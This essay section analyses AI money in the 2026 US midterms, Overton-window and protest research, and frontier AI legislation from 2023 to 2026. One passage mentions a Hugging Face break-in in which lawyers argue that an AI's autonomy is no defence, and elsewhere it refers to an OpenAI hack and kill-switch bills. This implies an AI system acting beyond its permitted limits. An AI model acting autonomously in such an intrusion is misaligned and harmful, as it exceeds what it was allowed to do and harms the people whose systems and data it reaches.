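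After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by 29 October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another possible reason is that donating to a certain winner earns goodwill at little risk. It also raises a super PAC's win rate. For example, White calculates that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A spokesman combined safe and close races to claim a success rate of about 92%.

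### Did AI decide races for Congress?

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, and that spending doesn't show how voters felt about AI. The table shows the main races in which AI groups spent money, using figures from White and Stan.

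| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District (Democratic primary) | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for the Republican | Democrat won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for the Republican | Democrat won |
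| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican in his primary | Democrat won |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat won |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation: $612,000 against her | Democrat won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican in his primary | Republican won |

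Democrats did very well in the general elections they contested, and the side that Leading the Future opposed or Public First backed won everywhere except in Alabama. These few races therefore can't show whether voters were punishing the AI industry or the Republican Party.

The wider results suggest that voters chose mainly by party. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. They won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, in a race where AI groups had spent only $81,000. Stan also cites a tally by Fortune in which most Republicans backed by either side of the AI dispute lost. If voters had mainly been choosing between strict and light AI rules, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than the others.

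Many voters wouldn't have known that AI money was involved. Curi reports that the television and digital ads from Leading the Future and Public First largely avoided mentioning AI. A voter who saw an ad about taxes or immigration was very unlikely to be reacting to its sponsor's views on safety testing.

South Carolina is the most likely exception. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, made AI an issue by calling her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have made Leading the Future's support a liability for Graham, whose race was the group's largest investment in a competitive general election. Andrews won, but Democrats also won in Texas and Kansas that night, so she might have won without the nickname.

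Campaigners who want regulation pointed to Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent money in six races and won all six. This is less impressive in a year when Democrats were winning almost everywhere. If each of its candidates had an 80% chance of winning without any help, and the races were independent of one another, the chance of six victories would have been:

0.8^6 = 0.26

The races weren't independent, because the same national swing affected all of them, so a clean sweep was probably even more likely than that. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report the group's record but concede that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional elections, even though they were writing for the Center for AI Safety, which would have liked to claim a victory. They also note that more voters cited other issues than cited AI.

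Before election day, industry groups argued that people didn't dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they hadn't caused, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The evidence on Congress mostly supports these arguments, but it also counts against the claim that the industry's money could decide elections. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. However, Public First had lost its own most expensive race in June, despite spending almost twice as much on Bores as his opponents did.

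In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, Jennifer Huddleston and Gardner (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, distinguish between AI's role in the campaign, its role in voters' decisions and the ballot measures, and the effect of the results on policy. The distinction is useful because AI can matter a great deal in one of these areas and very little in another. AI attracted tens of millions of dollars to the campaign and dominated 41 local votes, but there is no good evidence that it decided who won Congress.

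AI may also have influenced those races indirectly. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that it was connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and the sense that the government serves the wealthy. Some people who voted on the cost of living may have blamed data centres for their electricity bills. Researchers could test this by comparing counties with and without a disputed data centre. If Republicans lost more support in the counties with one, after allowing for differences in income, age and past voting, the disputes probably lost them votes.

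A few candidates campaigned openly on AI. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called it the most important issue of the election and linked it to jobs and affordability. He also wanted a new federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Curi. He won a competitive Senate seat. Supporting the ban evidently didn't prevent his win, though the national swing may have been enough to elect him whatever his views on AI.

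## The Overton window and political feasibility

Whether other politicians follow Abdul El-Sayed in supporting a ban on superintelligence depends largely on how much they think it would hurt them politically. The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can publicly support without expecting to lose office for it.

Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. Potential donors wanted to know why they should pay for research when only politicians can pass laws. According to the Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025), Overton answered that politicians can choose only from policies that society already accepts, and that think tanks can help change which policies those are. He arranged the options on each issue from the least government involvement to the most. On education, the options run from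 no government role to federal control of every school, and hardly any American politician supports either extreme.

In this account, politicians mostly find out where the window is and stay inside it. A brave politician can sometimes move it, but it usually moves because families, churches, campaigners and the media change what people regard as normal. The Center's example is drunk driving, which Americans treated leniently until the 1980s. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after her daughter was killed, and after decades of campaigning, every state now has tough penalties.

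ControlAI's experience in Westminster fits this account badly, because more than 100 lawmakers signed its warning about superintelligence with little public pressure. But the Mackinac Center adds that politicians are bound by what is popular "or at least their sense of it", which can be wrong. If lawmakers overestimate the risk of speaking out, perhaps because colleagues hide their own views, a campaign can widen the window without changing any voter's mind.

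### What the window is not

The Overton window differs from majority opinion. In Politico's September 2026 poll, more Americans wanted AI development to pause than to continue, but a lawmaker who feared a super PAC might still have avoided the subject. Politicians can also safely hold views that most voters reject, if few of those voters care about the issue.

The Overton window also does not show whether a policy would work. Voters might reward a senator for promising a worldwide ban on superintelligence even if nobody could enforce it, and a dull, easily enforced rule about security audits might have no supporters in Congress.

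John Kingdon's "policy window" is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Despite the similar name, it is a different idea from the Overton window. Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics develop mostly separately: officials notice a problem, specialists work on proposals that may have nothing to do with it, and elections and the public mood change for their own reasons. The window closes when attention moves on or the people in office change, so advocates need to have their proposals ready. An opinion article on ArcaMax applies this to AI and argues for "prepared legislation on the shelf" that would let the government shut down a dangerous system in a crisis.

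An Overton window can widen without a policy window opening. By early September 2026, the Hugging Face break-in had given Congress a problem to address, and Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. But President Trump was worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction, so the bill had almost no chance of becoming law. Even so, supporting a ban may have become politically safer than it was a year earlier.

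### Repetition and respected endorsers

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people find a statement more believable when they have heard it before. It is less clear that repetition makes a policy safer for politicians to support. *The myth of the Overton Window*, by the commentator Matthew Yglesias in Slow Boring, gives the example of same-sex marriage, which was close to unthinkable in American politics in 1991 and later became law. Its supporters repeated themselves for years, but they also had arguments that persuaded people. Followers of Henry George have argued since 1879 for replacing all other taxes with a tax on land, and no American state has done so.

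Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks the idea of a pause in AI development has moved quickly through the Overton window. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls that when she started organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible. She argues that people forget such resistance once campaigners have overcome it. Her memory is useful evidence of what experts used to say, but AI also became more capable and data centres became unpopular in the same three years, so campaigners' repetition of their demand may deserve little of the credit.

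The evidence for respected endorsers is better. In *How Mainstream Politicians Erode Norms*, Valentim, Dinas and Ziblatt (2025) found that anti-immigrant statements weakened norms of tolerance more when they came from mainstream politicians than from radical-right ones. The mainstream politicians' statements seem to have changed what right-wing people thought was acceptable, while the radical-right politicians' statements caused a backlash on the left. If the same is true of AI, Ted Cruz's alarm should do more than Sanders's to make AI risk an acceptable subject for Republicans. But a norm against prejudice is very different from a view about technology, and the finding about who responded comes from subgroup comparisons, which are less reliable than the main result.

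An endorser's reputation can also change how much voters punish a given position. In *Discounting extreme positions*, Balcells, Martínez and vanderWilden (2025) ran an experiment in Spain and found that moderate voters punished a far-right party less for extreme statements about LGBTQ people when it was treated as a normal party, because they doubted that it meant them. Treating the party as normal didn't reduce the punishment for embracing Spain's authoritarian past. Similarly, a politician might be able to support an AI ban without losing votes because voters don't take the promise seriously, but that wouldn't make a ban more likely.

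### Extreme proposals and radical flanks

Many people now use Overton's name for a tactic he didn't propose, which is to demand something extreme so that a milder demand looks reasonable. Yglesias compares it to a cinema that sells an enormous drink to make the medium one seem sensible. He accepts that the tactic sometimes works. Sanders's 2016 campaign for government health insurance made Joe Biden's 2020 health plan look moderate, but Yglesias thinks it helped because government insurance was a defensible idea that other countries already used. He argues that "abolish the police" instead made Democratic leaders afraid to take up police reform at all.

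Researchers have mostly studied this question through "radical flanks", groups with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest of their movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one activist group, then about a second, moderate group whose description was always the same. The researchers varied whether the first group had radical demands and whether it used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic and dousing streets with animal blood.

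Radical tactics by one group increased support for a more moderate one. In the experiment on climate groups, average support rose from 69.3 to 73.2, a small effect of about 0.14 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than one who hadn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

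Radical demands did not have this effect. In the experiment on animal rights, support for the moderate group was almost the same whether the first group wanted better farms or an end to all use of animals for food. But the radical demand reduced support for the first group about twice as much as radical tactics did (1.9 points against 1.0 on the same scale). This suggests that calling for a ban on superintelligence may not help the campaign for safety tests, since a ban is a radical demand and most of the marches for a pause have been lawful. However, other survey experiments found that adding an extreme policy to a list made the moderate policy on the same side look more central and won it some support. The difference may be that those experiments asked people to judge policies, whereas Simpson and his colleagues asked them to judge groups.

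Simpson and colleagues also point out that contrast is easiest to produce when people read about two groups within minutes. Outside an experiment, people may not distinguish between the groups. In six earlier experiments, Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests made people identify less with the cause itself, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. In two experiments reported in *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical flank increased support for the moderates in a British dispute over university catering, but only reduced support for the radicals in an American dispute over fracking.

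### Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil

In April 2019, the British climate group Extinction Rebellion blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, surveyed 832 people before, during and after the protest and found that concern about the environment had risen. The BBC also broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change during those ten days, so the protest may not have caused all of the rise.

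Kenward and Brick also randomly assigned 1,441 other people to see different reports of the protest or none. A BBC report and the group's own video increased support for activism, and a Daily Mail article reduced it. These differences probably help explain why opinions of activism became more polarised. Kenward was a member of Extinction Rebellion, which arranged the data collection. But he and Brick published their analysis plan in advance, and they reported that the protest had not led to better environmental policy.

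Just Stop Oil used much smaller protests to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. In November 2022, its members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) later reported the result in a scientific journal.

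A United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time, and people who followed the news closely would have heard about both. The lab replies that the summit should then also have increased these people's support for climate policies. Support did rise overall, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others. This is a reasonable answer, but it also suggests that the protest helped a moderate organisation without helping the policies it wanted. Weak evidence suggested that people who already disliked environmental groups became less supportive of climate policies.

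*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers the group's three-year campaign. British newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, shortly after coverage of Just Stop Oil rose. But when the researchers asked 250 people what the group wanted, only 17 gave a reasonably accurate answer, and 16% of the public viewed the group favourably. Opinion moved against a ban on new licences in mid-2023, mainly among Conservative voters, and had moved back by February 2025. The researchers attribute the temporary shift to the government's arguments, since so few people knew what the protesters wanted.

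The activists themselves suffered the clearest backlash. Ministers used Just Stop Oil to justify tougher protest laws, and one called the Labour Party the group's "political wing". Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a British experiment in which disruptive protests reduced support for the protesters but increased concern about the climate.

In the broadest test so far, researchers randomly chose 100 real news articles about disruptive protests and showed them to 2,573 people. Vandeweerdt's preliminary results, in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, compare these readers with 649 people who read nothing. The readers were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem. Support for three environmental policies rose by about 3 points from 47%, while the share who saw themselves as environmentalists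 fell by about 5 points from 54%. A simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the rise in policy support is less certain than the fall in the share of environmentalists.

Climate campaigners began with a public that was already worried and had heard the argument for decades. Fewer people know about AI risk, so a disruptive protest might teach more of them about it, or it might fix the subject in their minds as the concern of people who block roads. *tlevin's shortform* argues that AI safety advocates rely too much on the idea of the Overton window and forget that radical proposals can make their allies look unreasonable. tlevin prefers small wins that are hard to reverse and bring the ideal policy closer. Others reply that the boldest moves so far, such as the 2023 pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation, appear to have helped. tlevin admits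 to knowing of little systematic evidence either way.

### How far opinion moves policy

All these ways of widening the window matter less if politicians ignore the public anyway. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro tested this in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983). They found 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which American opinion on a policy had clearly changed, and checked what the government did next. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases and in the opposite direction in 22%. In most of the rest it didn't change. So when policy moved, it followed opinion about two-thirds of the time:

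43 / (43 + 22) = 0.66

Policy would have matched opinion half the time by chance. It matched more often when opinion changed a lot, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But something else, such as a war, could have changed both opinion and policy.

Paul Burstein reviewed later research in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003). Public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests he found, and more strongly on salient issues. He warned that researchers tend to study issues the public cares about, because those are the ones pollsters ask about. The figure for all policies is therefore probably lower.

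Martin Gilens and Page reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and recorded whether each change happened within four years. Once they accounted for the views of people near the top of the income scale and of organised interest groups, the views of people with middle incomes had almost no effect. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

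Critics answered that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), went back to the same data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 7 points:

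1.96 × √(0.25 / 185) = 0.07

The result is therefore compatible with equal influence. Gilens and Page could reply that average citizens may get what they want only when some powerful group happens to agree with them, which is not the same as having influence. The criticism weakens the claim that the public has no influence, but it doesn't show how much influence the public has.

Research has found that public opinion and policy are more closely linked when an issue is salient. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mainly decide what happens. The public still didn't rank AI highly in 2026. Because few people base their vote on it, a lawmaker can ignore a majority that wants stricter rules, but she can also propose a ban without losing many votes. If she did, the main threat to her career would come from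 donors and party leaders.

### The public as a thermostat

Policy also affects opinion. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Wlezien compared public opinion to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. He put the idea in an equation:

R = P* − P

People's demand for more of a policy depends on the gap between the amount they prefer and the amount they currently have. New laws increase the amount they have, which should lower demand even if nobody's preferences change. Wlezien found this pattern in American public opinion on spending, most clearly on defence. As the military budget grew in the early 1980s, fewer people wanted it to grow further.

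Suppose that the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10:

| Situation | Preferred level | Current level | Demand for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rules exist | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Congress passes a moderate law | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| An incident frightens people | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Congress passes a very strict law | 8 | 9 | −1 |

In this invented example, demand is lower after the incident (3) than at the start (4), even though people want stricter rules than before. A pollster who asked only whether the government should do more might conclude that people had stopped worrying. A better poll would also ask which rules people ultimately want, such as mandatory tests or a ban.

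Public opinion can respond thermostatically to policy only if people notice what the government has done. Most people have some idea of whether military spending is rising, but few will read an AI law. A law with an impressive title could reduce demand for regulation without reducing the danger, while a strong but obscure rule might not affect opinion. AI also differs from most areas of spending because the danger may keep growing, which would increase how much regulation people want and make existing rules seem inadequate.

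If Wlezien is right, tlevin's small wins have a drawback, because each modest law reduces public pressure for the next. But lawmakers may be less nervous about strengthening an existing law than about passing the first one. American drunk-driving laws became stricter over decades without a revolt, apparently because the public came to want stricter laws too. The loss of pressure is a bigger concern for campaigners who expect to get only one major law than for those who expect to return every few years.

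### Can the window predict anything?

The most serious objection to the Overton window is that it can explain any outcome, because people judge whether a bill was inside the window by whether it passed. Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Lichtenberg wrote that the window was "more open than ever" on AI extinction. His evidence was that Cruz, Sanders and millions of people on X had reacted, but the window was supposed to explain those reactions.

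To avoid this circularity, researchers need to measure the window separately from the outcome. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026), a computer simulation study, defines the window as the range of views people can express without being penalized, and penalties can be observed. The Mackinac Center uses the term "Overton's Revenge" for what may happen to politicians who act outside the window. For any AI proposal, researchers should record who sponsors it, which parties the sponsors come from, and whether they are penalized for it.

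The identity of the sponsors matters because some politicians have little to lose. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He has held his Senate seat comfortably for years, so his support shows little about what a senator in a close race could risk. The date of his bill does show that Coxon's resignation can't have prompted the first proposals for a ban. Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in both the United States and Britain on the day of the resignation.

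Judged by party support, the window for a ban still looked narrow that month. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) described a campaign from one wing of one party. Cruz had expressed alarm, but sponsoring a bill is politically riskier. A ban sponsored by members of both parties, including some in competitive seats, would be much better evidence that the window had widened.

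The price is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers could compare each sponsor's next election result with what the party, the district and the national swing would predict. Suppose that results usually differ from such predictions by about 5 points, and that 20 sponsors stand for re-election. The margin of error for their average penalty would be:

1.96 × 5 / √20 = 2.2

An electoral penalty of 1 point would be too small to detect, but it could end a career in a close seat. Politicians who expect to be punished for sponsoring a bill are also less likely to sponsor one. Researchers would therefore also have to look for other consequences, such as lost donations, primary challengers and hostile advertising. Alex Bores faced such advertising and lost his primary, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters hadn't necessarily rejected Bores's views. Even when voters accept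 a policy, supporting it can be dangerous for a politician if its opponents will pay to defeat him.

These tests are useful only if people state their predictions beforehand. They can do so now for the new Congress that meets in January 2027. If the events of 2026 widened the window for a ban, it is likely to gain more sponsors from a wider mix of parties, even in months when AI is out of the news. If those events produced only another wave of attention, few politicians are likely to join after the headlines fade, and some who spoke up in September are likely to go quiet.

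## What lawmakers proposed and passed, 2023 to 2026

The record since 2023 already allows a rough version of these tests. Measures are easier to compare when they are sorted by how tightly they would restrict the companies that build frontier models, the most powerful AI systems of their time:

1. Voluntary promises, which companies can break without a legal penalty.
2. Disclosure duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents.
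3. Mandatory testing, by the government or by outside auditors.
4. Approval before release, which lets the government keep a model off the market.
5. A pause or ban on developing some kinds of AI.

The table applies this scale to the main American measures.

| Year | Strongest proposed | Strongest with sponsors from both parties | Strongest enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Approval before release (Blumenthal and Hawley's outline) | The same outline | No law, but a presidential order required disclosure |
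| 2024 | Approval before release (Romney's bill) | The same bill | No law, after a veto in California |
| 2025 | Mandatory testing (Hawley and Blumenthal's bill) | The same bill | Disclosure (California and New York) |
| 2026 | Ban (Sanders and Casar's bill) | Power to block a release (SAFE AI Act draft) | Disclosure (Illinois) |

Proposals did not reach the top of the scale until 2026, and no law has gone above the second step. The middle column is more surprising because it starts high, dips in 2025 and then recovers.

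In September 2023 two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline that would require companies to get a licence for their most powerful models. OpenAI was openly asking for licensing at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In December 2024 Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four other senators introduced a bill that would have a new Commerce Department office review the largest models before release. Approval before release therefore had supporters in both parties well before the alarms of 2026, which may only have revived the idea.

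The scale doesn't measure how many companies a rule covers, how detailed it is or who enforces it. A short outline from two senators is a much less serious attempt at a law than a full draft, so the recovery in 2026 may be larger than the scale shows.

### From promises to disclosure

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but imposed no obligations.

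President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. The state could also have sued them over a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used and could give the public a false sense of security. Much of the industry and several of California's Democrats in Congress had opposed it.

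A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't require outside audits, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue for the year.

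SB 53 largely turned an existing promise into a duty, because 16 companies had already agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Lawyers suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in have also put the law to an unplanned use, citing it to argue that the AI's autonomy is no defence, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

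New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, followed a similar course. It passed the legislature in June 2025 with a clause forbidding companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Illinois also had a frontier AI law by October 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

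### The attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz had championed the provision and negotiated a shorter version, but when the deal collapsed he voted with nearly everyone else to drop it. Some opponents mainly wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or on copying musicians' voices. The vote is therefore poor evidence that senators worried about extinction, but it does show they saw little danger in rejecting something the industry wanted.

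That autumn, supporters again tried and failed to attach an override to a bill that Congress had to pass. On 11 December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). Bullock (2025), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the order was virtually identical in substance to a controversial draft leaked in November. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

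Congress had passed very little AI legislation to replace the states' laws. In December 2025, the only enacted law listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The annual defence bill also set rules for how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

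In 2026 the proposals to override state laws began to offer more in return.

| Date | Proposal | Override of state laws | Federal rules offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Ten years, most AI laws | None |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Three years, laws on developing AI models | Safety rules for frontier models |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws | A duty of care and power to block unsafe models |
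| December 2026 | FRONTIER (revised), MONITOR and SAFE AI | None for stronger state laws | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models |

The June draft came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Besides overriding state laws, it covered a voluntary testing programme and the disclosure of mass layoffs caused by AI (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). It quickly drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

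The Senate draft, which Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, offered stronger federal powers but kept the override of state laws. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". This change may not be final, since Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) treats the June draft as a possible starting point for the next Congress.

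### Controls without a law

The tightest American controls on AI in 2026 came from the executive branch, not a legislature. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the order's clause against mandatory licensing as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

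Within two weeks the government was deciding who could use particular models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. A small group of organisations regained access to Mythos 5 later that month. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that officials had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

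The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these actions amounted to licensing. They belong on the fourth step of the five-step scale, two steps above any American law. But the government didn't have to publish its criteria or treat companies alike. Trahan complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert, said that almost nobody in his field thought the action against Fable had a factual basis, because models already on the market posed the same risks.

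The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

At the end of September the White House announced another set of promises, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to strengthen internal controls, hire independent auditors and have a committee of their boards review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Amazon and Microsoft, which made promises in 2023, were not among the six.

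The new promises were more specific than those of 2023, but the government was again relying on companies to keep their word. In early December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

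### The bills before Congress

On 23 July Trahan and Obernolte turned the safety rules in their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. This took them seven weeks, which is fast for Congress, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

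Three stronger proposals were circulating by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check companies.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models become more capable.

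Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately. If AI progress continues at its 2026 pace, companies could release several generations of models before the main rules apply.

The sponsors give a better idea of what each party will accept.

| Proposal | Main power | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Disclosure and outside audits | 3 of 6 |
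| SAFE AI Act draft | Binding standards and power to block releases | 1 of 3 |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations and power to block releases | None |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | None |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban on superintelligence | None |

Republican support mostly falls as the proposals get stronger. The revised FRONTIER Act is an exception, since it requires less than the SAFE AI Act but has no Republican sponsor. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, so it may gain one. The one Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said it would give companies clear rules and leave room for states to set their own (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

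Republican support matters even though Democrats will control Congress from January, because Trump opposed AI legislation as late as September and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The December bills expire when this Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. For now, the bills are better evidence of what their sponsors are willing to support publicly than of what Congress will pass.

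### Pauses, bans and data centres

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence is on the top step of the scale. They announced it in early September, when the Senate was in recess and Congress was busy with other matters (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

California lawmakers introduced three AI bills on 7 December. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. SB 27 would limit the computing power companies can use for AI research, set a minimum for their safety spending and make them wait before using new models to develop the next ones. AB 1, the mildest, would strengthen SB 53. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1.

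The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports SB 27 and AB 1, writes that SB 27 would have been far outside the Overton window a year earlier (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). The bill's introduction is some evidence for this. But Democrats dominate California's legislature, so a bold AI bill carries less political risk there than it would in a competitive district, and the legislature had already passed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Newsom leaves office in January, so a different governor will decide whether to sign the new bills if they pass.

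Some governors have been more willing to restrict AI construction than AI models. By July 2026 Hochul had backed a one-year ban on AI construction, according to a video published with Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Seven months earlier she had insisted on weakening the RAISE Act. The contrast suggests that whether a governor can safely support a measure depends heavily on which part of the industry it affects. Opposition to local data centres had also risen sharply over those seven months, and Hochul was running for re-election.

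### Retreats in Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 went further than any American law. It requires companies to test the most capable general-purpose models and reduce serious risks from them. It also sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Most of those rules were due to apply from August 2026.

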